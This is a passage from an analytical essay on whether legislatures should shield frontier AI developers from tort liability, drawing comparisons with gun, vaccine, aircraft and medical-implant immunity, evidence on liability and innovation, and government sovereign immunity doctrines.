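At least 33 municipalities sued gun manufacturers between 1998 and 2004, some under new legal theories such as negligent marketing. The industry's supporters said the lawsuits could destroy it, while opponents said the cases were already failing. In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most claims over crimes committed with a gun that worked as intended.

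Congress gave the gun industry immunity without creating a fund for victims. It justified the immunity partly by noting that governments already regulate guns heavily, but Grey points out that no federal agency has authority over their safe design.

The act has six exceptions, but claimants have generally succeeded with only one, which allows suits against companies that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of the children killed at Sandy Hook used it to sue Remington under Connecticut's unfair trade practices law and settled for $73 million. Courts disagree about whether the broken law must be specifically about guns.

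This immunity resembles the proposals to protect AI developers from claims over misuse. But the comparison has the same weakness as Ball's phone analogy, because the developer of a hosted model can monitor its users and cut them off.

### How closely the cases resemble frontier AI

| Industry | Had companies left the market? | Compensation from another source | Safety approval before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
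| Online services | No | None | None |
| Childhood vaccines | Yes | A no-fault programme | Yes |
| Pandemic treatments | No, but an emergency required speed | A limited fund | Yes, sometimes in a faster form |
| Small aircraft | Yes | None | Yes |
| Guns | No, though supporters predicted it | None | None for design |
| Frontier AI, under SB 3444 or the RISE Act | No | None | None |

Vaccines and aircraft are the best precedents for immunity, but frontier AI differs from both on every point compared, except that aircraft passengers also had no compensation fund. Frontier AI looks more like online services in 1996, when Congress granted immunity before it knew what the industry would become. Online services also had the most impressive growth of the industries compared, so both supporters and opponents of immunity can cite them.

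None of the four cases shows what would have happened under a narrower law. Online services might also have grown under a rule that made them liable only after they ignored a warning about a post. The cases also provide little evidence about catastrophes. A single vaccine injury, plane crash or shooting rarely causes losses on a national scale. A nuclear accident could come closer to that scale, and Congress combined its cap on liability for nuclear power with compulsory insurance and an industry pool.

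### Does liability reduce innovation?

Liability can affect both how much companies innovate and what they develop. It makes new products more expensive to sell, which could reduce innovation. But it also rewards safer designs, which steers companies toward developing them and may increase spending on research.

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending. At low to moderate costs, more liability went with more innovation, but at very high costs it went with less. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to the size of the business by 15%, so a company that would otherwise spend 4% of its sales on research would spend 4.6%. The study compared companies with one another and did not follow a change in the law, so some of the link could run the other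 way. Companies that invent more may have riskier products and pay more for insurance.

The best evidence that liability can reduce innovation comes from medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt. Its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money. Other suppliers of plastics and silicone realised they could be sued too. Implants brought them little revenue, so many stopped selling to implant makers.

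Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect using American patents applied for between 1985 and 1995. They compared implants with other medical devices before and after the bankruptcy, leaving out jaw and breast implants because those products had themselves failed. Patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which had better access to other suppliers. This suggests that much of the fall came from the shortage of materials, not just from patients' fear of implants. Galasso and Luo estimated that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, before subtracting any benefit from fewer product failures.

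In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting gradually recovered four to five years later, though Galasso and Luo did not try to estimate the exemption's effect precisely.

They mention AI as a field where the same thing could happen. A frontier developer also sells a general-purpose input to many small companies. If hospital start-ups produced most of the developer's lawsuits and little of its revenue, the developer might stop serving them. But a developer trains the behaviour that causes the harm, whereas DuPont did not design the jaw implants. The 1998 exemption also left victims a claim against the implant's manufacturer. SB 3444 and the RISE Act would instead protect the company that designed the model.

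#### Lawsuits against the manufacturer itself

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major group of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. Competitors' applications in that category also fell, but by less. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, and other categories were unaffected.

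The companies did not reduce their patenting, so they seem to have delayed products more than they abandoned research. More of their patents concerned safety, and devices introduced during or after the lawsuits had fewer reports of deaths and injuries than earlier ones.

To test whether lawsuits caused the delay, the economists used two circumstances that happened to affect how likely people were to sue. For twenty years, the device regulator kept reports about some products out of its public database. After the *Riegel* decision in 2008, there were fewer lawsuits over devices that had passed the strictest federal review. Both tests supported the original result.

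In an earlier study, the same economists found that medical device patents declined significantly in states that reduced doctors' malpractice liability. Doctors who expect fewer lawsuits may have less reason to buy safer equipment. Protecting professionals or deployers from liability could similarly weaken demand for safer AI.

These studies measure patents, research budgets and device applications, not AI releases, which happen much faster. A seven-year delay would matter far more for a model than for an artificial hip. Still, the studies give little support to the idea that liability generally stops innovation. The implant case shows a narrower danger, that a supplier will withdraw if it may have to pay for harm caused by other companies' products. A law that clearly divides responsibility between developers and deployers would address that danger more directly than immunity for developers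 would.

### Grey's four tests applied to frontier AI

Grey wants legislatures to answer four questions with evidence before they take away tort claims. Anita Bernstein, who reviewed Grey's article for the legal website Jotwell, likes the idea but asks how to make legislators cooperate. She suggests that courts could look for those answers when someone challenges an immunity.

State courts already have some power to strike down immunity statutes. About forty state constitutions guarantee access to the courts for a remedy. Grey cites a 2023 decision in which an Arizona appeals court struck down a statute that protected health care providers from ordinary negligence claims during a public emergency. A state law giving AI developers immunity could face a similar challenge, although courts interpret these guarantees differently.

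#### What public interest does the immunity serve?

Grey gives the most weight to public health emergencies and less to economic growth. AI developers could argue that their models will help discover drugs, and that slowing AI down will harm everyone if nearly every industry comes to depend on it. Airlines made a similar argument after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Congress capped their liability within eleven days.

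The counterargument is that a technology can be valuable without needing immunity. Governments can support it with tax credits or subsidies without limiting injured people's claims. Some scholars wanted to shield the makers of self-driving cars from liability so that a safer technology could grow, but Grey considers those proposals premature, because technical problems are more likely than liability to have held the industry back. The public interest seems strong enough to justify immunity for a few uses of AI, such as developing a vaccine in a pandemic, but it is a much weaker reason to cover everything a frontier developer might sell.

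#### Is liability a real threat to the industry?

Developers can point to nearly 100 lawsuits, insurers that are excluding AI from coverage, and the possibility of a judgment that exceeds the company's value. They can also fairly say that a new industry has no long record of claims to prove its case for immunity.

Industries have given legislators unreliable predictions about liability before. In 2001, Congress accepted the airlines' account of the danger they faced from liability without investigating it, and some scholars doubt that the victims' claims would have succeeded. AI developers also have difficulty arguing that liability will ruin them while telling courts, as OpenAI does, that the current claims have no legal basis.

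Frontier AI does not pass this test on the evidence available in 2026, because developers are still releasing models despite the lawsuits. It could pass if developers began refusing to serve hospitals, as polymer suppliers refused to serve implant makers, because legislators would then have a specific problem to solve.

#### What would the public lose?

Tort claims deter carelessness, compensate victims and hold companies accountable. Ball gives supporters of immunity a good argument about deterrence. He believes liability only weakly encourages companies to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme losses. If he is right, immunity for catastrophes would weaken deterrence only a little, and safety rules might do more than liability to prevent them.

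Victims would still need money. The cap on airlines' liability came with a fund, and 97% of eligible people had applied by its deadline. Families of the dead received almost $6 billion, and fewer than 90 people sued instead. SB 3444 would have provided no such fund for the 400 factories.

Even a generous compensation fund does not investigate the company. Congress later created a commission to study the attacks, but Grey notes that its report did not specifically address the airlines' failures. Immunity can also affect everyday decisions, and New York's attorney general found that it may have led nursing homes to make "financially motivated" choices during the pandemic. A law giving AI companies immunity would need both a fund and an investigator with real powers to replace most of what it took away. SB 3444 and the RISE Act provided neither.

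#### Could the immunity be narrower?

Grey wants any immunity to interfere with tort claims as little as possible. Supporters of the AI bills can say they tried to limit that interference, since the RISE Act covers only professional use and SB 3444 covered only catastrophes. But a narrow immunity can still block the most important claims, as SB 3444 would have done.

a16z suggests caps on damages and a statute of repose, modelled on the vaccine programme and the aircraft act. The vaccine limits came with no-fault compensation, which a16z does not propose for AI. A statute of repose would also work strangely for models. An 18-year deadline would hardly matter if developers replace their models every year or two. A two-year deadline would mainly protect companies that release their weights, since strangers can keep using those models for years.

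The firm also proposes experiments in which developers get temporary relief from specific rules while officials collect data. This fits Grey's test better than a permanent shield does, because legislators could let the relief expire if it caused too much harm. But people injured during the experiment would bear their own losses unless the developers or the government compensated them.

The exemption for implant suppliers suggests a narrower immunity for AI, covering companies that rent computing power to a developer but have no part in designing or testing the model. Their position is much like DuPont's. Such companies might rarely lose a negligence case anyway, but a clear exemption would give them less reason to turn away risky customers, and victims could still sue the developer.

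## Government immunity as a model for AI companies

Sovereign immunity, the oldest liability shield in American law, prevents people from suing a government without its consent. It grew out of the English principle that the king can do no wrong. Legislatures have given up much of this immunity since the 1940s, and the reasons for keeping the rest mostly don't apply to a company. AI developers might still see a precedent in it, because governments also do useful and dangerous work on a huge scale.

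### How people sue the federal government

The United States is immune from lawsuits by default, but Congress broadly waived that immunity in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. The act makes the United States liable "in the same manner and to the same extent as a private individual", according to the text in Advocate's *The Federal Tort Claim Act and the discretionary function exception*. It then restores immunity through 13 exceptions, according to the law firm Kreindler's page *Discretionary Function Exception*.

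The most important exception covers discretionary functions, and it applies even if officials abuse their discretion. Congressional Research Service (2024) describes a two-part test: the employee's conduct must have involved judgement or choice, and policy considerations must have influenced it. If an agency builds a mountain road without guardrails because it thinks the money would save more lives elsewhere, a driver who goes over the edge gets no compensation, even if the decision was foolish. But if the agency's own rules required a guardrail there and the crew forgot to install it, nobody made a policy choice and the driver's claim can proceed.

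The exception can protect officials of any rank. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to regulators who supervised a bank's day-to-day business, because protection depends on the nature of the conduct.

Other exceptions bar claims by soldiers injured in service and most claims for intentional wrongs such as assault, unless a law enforcement officer committed the wrong (Congressional Research Service, 2007). The Supreme Court also held in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972) that the federal government is not strictly liable for unusually dangerous activities (cited by LSU Law Center).

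Richards recounts in *Federal Tort Claims Act Reader* that before 1942, Congress considered bills with narrower exemptions for particular activities, such as the postal service and tax collection. The 1942 draft added a general exception for discretion, which can cover activities nobody had foreseen. The act's waiver of immunity is just as general, so a victim of an unforeseen kind of carelessness can sue unless an exception applies. Although the act starts from immunity, it therefore treats most unforeseen harms much as a liability statute would.

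### Pennsylvania's list and Washington's general rule

US states have applied both default liability and default immunity to government. According to a legal treatise quoted in Kenny's *Dangers, Duties, and Deterrence* (2024), about thirty states generally abolish immunity but keep it for specified situations, while a second group generally keeps immunity and lists the claims it allows. Washington makes its state and local governments liable to the same extent as a private person or company. Pennsylvania makes local agencies immune unless the claim fits one of nine categories.

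The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Matters Affecting Government Units* lists the exceptions to immunity: vehicles, other people's belongings in the agency's care, land and buildings, trees and traffic controls, utilities, streets, pavements, animals, and sexual abuse. The claimant must also prove negligence. Except in sexual abuse cases, everyone hurt in the same incident can together recover at most $500,000. If a city bus crashes and injures 50 people, that is an average of at most $10,000 each.

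The legislature wrote eight of these categories decades before cities could use modern AI. Suppose a Pennsylvania city uses four AI systems carelessly and each one injures somebody:

| What happens | Does an exception apply? |
|---|---|
| A self-driving street sweeper hits a cyclist | Yes, because it is a self-propelled vehicle |
| Software turns two crossing traffic lights green | Yes, if the city knew or should have known about the problem in time to fix it |
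| A police robot dog breaks a bystander's arm | Disputed. The list covers police dogs, but a robot isn't an animal, so the victim would have to argue that it is a vehicle |
| An emergency call system sends an ambulance to the wrong town and the patient dies | Probably not, because no category covers bad information |

In Washington, all four victims could sue for negligence without finding a category.

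#### How courts read the list

Pennsylvania's courts interpret the exceptions narrowly. In *Mascaro v. Youth Study Center*, a prisoner escaped from a badly maintained detention centre, burgled a family's home and sexually assaulted two family members. The family sued under the exception for land and buildings. The state supreme court rejected the claim because the condition of the building had only made it easier for somebody else to hurt them. If a court interpreted an AI statute's exception for "defective models" this way, the exception might not cover a flaw that let a hacker in.

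Victims sometimes win the argument about categories. In 2018 the same court allowed a claim by a nine-year-old who ran into a concrete gym wall during a relay race, because the wall was part of the building. But in an earlier case, it had decided that a missing guardrail was not a "dangerous condition of streets".

Even a recent exception to immunity can leave people out. In 2019, after scandals over the abuse of children in churches and schools, Pennsylvania's legislature added an exception for sexual abuse, but defined the abuse by reference to a criminal provision that covers only victims under 18. A man then sued Philadelphia, alleging that jail staff had sexually assaulted him and that the city had failed to train and monitor them. McCaffery (2026) wrote for the state supreme court in *City of Philadelphia v. J.S., Sr. and C.S* that the exception did not apply because the man was an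 adult. A lower court had reached the same result for a 19-year-old student with an intellectual disability who was assaulted by a substitute bus driver. One judge in her case called the gap "a glaring and inequitable oversight".

Arizona's courts read immunities narrowly instead, because liability is the general rule there, as vLex's *Governmental Immunity* explains. The default can therefore affect how courts interpret ambiguous wording. It is unclear which approach a court would take to an AI shield. A developer would cite Pennsylvania and ask the court to read the shield's exceptions narrowly. Claimants could answer that a company has no sovereign immunity, so the shield is itself an exception and the court should read it narrowly.

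#### Who gets the list changed

Legislators sometimes add exceptions to immunity. Colorado barred most lawsuits against school districts, but in 2015, two years after a gunman killed a student, Claire Davis, the state allowed claims over school violence. In Ohio, a news investigation drew attention to a legal defence for police officers who drive negligently on the way to an emergency. A bill to repeal it failed, and the legislature instead passed a new immunity for some claims over police conduct in hospitals.

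Kenny argues that legislators respond to popular victims and neglect those with little influence, such as prisoners. Utah, for instance, bars claims for injuries arising from imprisonment, whether the victim is a prisoner or someone a prisoner attacked. Among people harmed by AI, parents of injured children might get an exception to immunity much sooner than scattered strangers like the man who lost his work permit.

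### Do the reasons for immunity fit a private developer?

The separation of powers is one reason for government immunity. If a jury could award damages because a state built a road instead of a hospital, it would in effect be rewriting the state's budget. Even Washington State keeps immunity for basic policy decisions. An AI developer also makes trade-offs, such as between another month of testing and an earlier release, but a jury that reviews the developer's decision doesn't overrule an elected body. Juries already review similar decisions by carmakers.

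This reason doesn't justify immunity for all government conduct either. Kenny draws on law professor Harold Krent's distinction between policy decisions and acts such as careless driving or medical malpractice. Officials and legislators can debate a policy in advance, but they don't debate whether a driver should run a red light. An engineer who mistakenly leaves a test network connected to the internet is much more like the driver than like a legislator.

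Government immunity also protects taxpayers' money. A city that pays damages has to raise taxes or cut services, which hurts residents who did nothing wrong. An AI developer's investors may also be blameless, but they chose to invest and keep the profits in good years. The company can also pass part of the cost on to its customers, whereas giving it immunity would leave some of the cost to taxpayers.

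The best argument for government immunity is that governments can't stop doing dangerous work. Washington State Association of Counties' *Under Pressure* (2026) points out that the legislature requires counties to provide services such as jails and policing, which private companies often consider too risky. A county that can't afford the liability for its jail still has to run one. An AI developer, by contrast, can delay a model, limit what it does, refuse a customer or leave the market. Competition may make those choices expensive, but no law forces a developer to release a frontier model.

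Governments usually don't profit from these services. When they run something like a business, they often lose their immunity, according to Claims Journal's *Governmental Immunity And The Code Of Pirates*. Lawyers call such activities proprietary, and a court in North Carolina once applied the label to a city's airport. Courts have had great trouble deciding which activities are proprietary, but selling subscriptions to a chatbot would clearly be one. Treating a developer like a government would therefore give it immunity for the kind of commercial activity for which many governments are liable.

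Finally, voters can remove officials who tolerate careless work. This is weak protection for a prisoner or a visitor from another state, but a stranger injured by a developer's model has even less influence over that developer. Shareholders elect the company's directors and generally want it to pay as little compensation as possible.

#### A government can tax to pay a judgment

Governments also differ from companies in how they pay very large judgments. In Pennsylvania, a court can consider the taxes an underinsured local agency would need to raise, or let the agency pay over up to ten years. A county with 200,000 households that owed $20 million and paid over ten years would need $10 a year from each household, before interest.

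An AI developer cannot levy taxes, so it may be unable to pay damages and may disappear after a catastrophe. Local governments can also go bankrupt, as Detroit did in 2013, but they continue to exist and collect taxes afterwards.

Carrying little insurance is therefore safer for a government than for a company. This difference is a reason to require developers to carry insurance, but not to give them immunity, which would also protect assets that victims could otherwise collect.

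Plaintiffs may target a defendant because it can pay. Before 1986, Washington State applied joint and several liability, so a county that was 10% at fault for a $1 million injury could have to pay all of it. The county would now usually pay only its $100,000 share, although the old rule still applies if the victim was blameless. A rich AI developer could also complain that its wealth makes it a target, but a legislature can address that by changing how defendants share the loss.

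### What liability costs Washington's counties

Washington shows what can happen when a government gives up most of its immunity. The state accepted general liability for itself in 1961 and extended the rule to local governments in 1967. The counties' association reports steep increases in recent costs:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Claims sent to the Washington Counties Risk Pool, which has 24 members | Up more than 60% since 2020–21 |
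| What the pool must be ready to pay on a claim, above the county's deductible, before private insurers contribute | From $100,000 in 2018 to $4 million in 2026 |
| Private insurers' premiums for the pool's members | Up more than 380% since 2018 |
| Yakima County's yearly liability insurance costs | From $3.5 million in 2021 to $9.2 million |

One county has also received more than $500 million in child sexual abuse claims, many so old that it has no records or insurance for the period. The figures suggest serious pressure on small counties, but the association represents the defendants, wants the legislature to strengthen their immunity, and cites no independent check of the pool's figures.

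The figures also don't show how much of the increase comes from the 1967 law, which had been in force for about fifty years before this rise in premiums began. The association mentions several newer causes, including court rulings, higher standards for police and a bad global insurance market. The pool also doubled the minimum cover each member must buy, from $10 million to $20 million, which would raise premiums even if nothing else changed. A better test would compare similar counties in states with and without immunity over the same years, and count the losses of victims who could not sue.

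The association describes Washington's law as having "no partial immunities", but explains in the same paper that policy decisions, judges, prosecutors and legislators remain immune. It also says that counties had no immunity before 1961, yet faced mostly routine claims, such as those over damaged roads. The cost of general liability evidently depends on how courts define negligence and damages as well as on the default.

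A general liability rule for AI could become more expensive over time in the same way, though a developer, unlike a county, could withdraw its riskiest product.

Washington's legislature also found that limiting the cost later can be hard. In 1986 it capped damages for pain, distress and similar losses in all injury cases. Three years later, in *Sofie v. Fibreboard*, the state supreme court struck down the cap because it interfered with the right to have a jury decide damages. A state cap for AI developers could fail there for the same reason. Legislators who plan to start with full liability and add a cap later should check their state constitution first.

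### Immunity that ends where insurance begins

Several states waive immunity only as far as the government's liability insurance covers the claim. This looks like a sensible compromise because victims get some money and taxpayers pay only the premiums. In Missouri, claims over careless driving and dangerous public property can go ahead whether or not the government is insured. For most other claims, the victim's compensation depends on what insurance the agency bought.

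But the rule gives an agency a reason to buy less insurance, because buying a policy makes it liable for claims from which it would otherwise be immune. Suppose a city expects $60,000 a year in such claims, all of them otherwise valid, and an insurer offers to cover them for $80,000. If the city buys the policy, it pays $80,000 and its victims receive $60,000 on average. If it doesn't, it pays nothing and they receive nothing.

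A city can also buy insurance while keeping its immunity. In a Georgia case that Kenny describes, a city had a $5 million policy with a term that preserved its legal protections. The state's highest court therefore limited the claim to $700,000, the amount for which state law had waived immunity. The extra coverage was still useful to the city because state immunity doesn't block federal civil rights claims. Another Georgia court held that a county had not waived immunity by setting aside its own money for claims, since it had not bought insurance from somebody else.

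Kenny concludes that the effect of these statutes on carelessness is unclear at best. Insurance pools owned by local governments might choose wider cover than commercial insurers offer, and one in Georgia doesn't appear to preserve immunity in its policies. But a Missouri pool does preserve it, so public ownership alone doesn't solve the problem.

The incentive would be worse for an AI company. If a statute made a developer liable only up to the limit of its insurance, the developer could cancel its policy to reduce its liability to zero and save the premium. A legislature that wants to link liability to insurance should set the amount of cover itself and forbid policy terms that take the protection away from victims.

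### Where the comparison with government is stronger

#### Benefits to the public

Some of a developer's work benefits people who never pay for it, just as a fire inspection protects a whole street. Legislatures often protect inspectors from liability because a city that had to pay damages for every careless inspection might stop inspecting. A developer that scans public software for security flaws free of charge could likewise stop if it were liable for careless scans.

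This argument supports protecting that kind of work, but a developer may not need a new statute for that protection. Negligence law generally doesn't require anyone to rescue a stranger. If the scan missed an existing flaw, the developer would usually owe nothing unless it had given somebody an assurance or made the danger worse. Courts apply a similar idea to governments through the public duty doctrine, under which a duty to protect everybody doesn't automatically entitle each injured person to compensation. Kenny would rather have courts develop such limits case by case than have legislatures grant broad immunity.

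#### Work done to the government's orders

A company can share some of the government's protection when it does what the government told it to do. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and the co-pilot drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court said that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

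- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment followed them.
- The contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

The Court based this defence on the discretionary function exception, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone*. Even if the government is not liable for choosing a design, a lawsuit against the manufacturer would penalise that choice, and the manufacturer would pass the cost back to the government through higher prices.

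In 2026 the Supreme Court limited contractors' protection in two cases. In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, immigration detainees sued a private prison company that had them work for a dollar a day. The company claimed to share the government's immunity, relying on a 1940 decision that protects contractors for conduct the government lawfully "authorized and directed". Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case* quotes the Court's answer: "Sovereign immunity belongs alone to the government". A contractor may still have a defence, but if the trial judge rejects that defence, the contractor can't appeal immediately. FBT Gibbons' *A Shield, Not an Escape Hatch* notes that the federal government supported the detainees against its own contractor.

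The second case, *Hencely v. Fluor*, concerned a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. A wounded soldier sued the military contractor that had employed the bomber, alleging that it had let the bomber use tools and walk around unsupervised, against the army's instructions. According to Bracewell (2026), the Court allowed the claim by six votes to three because the government had neither required nor authorised that conduct. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Hencely v. Fluor Corp., et al* summarises *Boyle* as protecting a contractor only when the government directed the very conduct the victim is suing over.

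Suppose the army orders an AI system for drones and requires the developer to remove a step in which a human confirms each landing. The developer warns that this is dangerous, the army insists, and a landing drone injures a mechanic. The developer has a good defence, but it would have a much weaker one if the drone had crashed because of a training flaw the army knew nothing about. An official can precisely specify a physical part such as a hatch, but nobody can yet specify everything a neural network will do, so many harmful behaviours may fall outside the defence.

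An agency that buys an ordinary commercial model has specified even less. Giving the government access for testing would not normally qualify a developer for the contractor defence either, because testing a model is different from ordering its release. SB 3444 would have gone much further, since a developer could have gained protection from liability without any instruction from the government.

#### Public agencies that use AI

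A government agency that uses AI may itself be immune. The federal waiver of immunity covers wrongs by government employees, and an AI system isn't an employee, so the victim has to find an employee who acted carelessly. Suppose a federal hospital uses a model to decide which patients need urgent care and sends home a man having a heart attack. The decision to buy the system instead of hiring more nurses probably involved a policy choice, so a claim over it would fail. If hospital rules required a nurse to check every case and nobody checked his, his family would have a much better claim.

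Weil expects liability to have little effect on officials even where governments allow lawsuits, because officials respond more to political pressure than to money. He thinks governments' own use of AI will require other safeguards, such as AI systems designed to follow the law. If the federal government took over a frontier laboratory, victims would have to sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act. They could not rely on strict liability, and the government could claim immunity by describing the release of a dangerous model as a policy decision.

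For now, private companies build the models, so a patient who cannot sue a public hospital may still be able to sue the developer. If the developer were immune as well, the patient could prove that both had been careless and still recover nothing.
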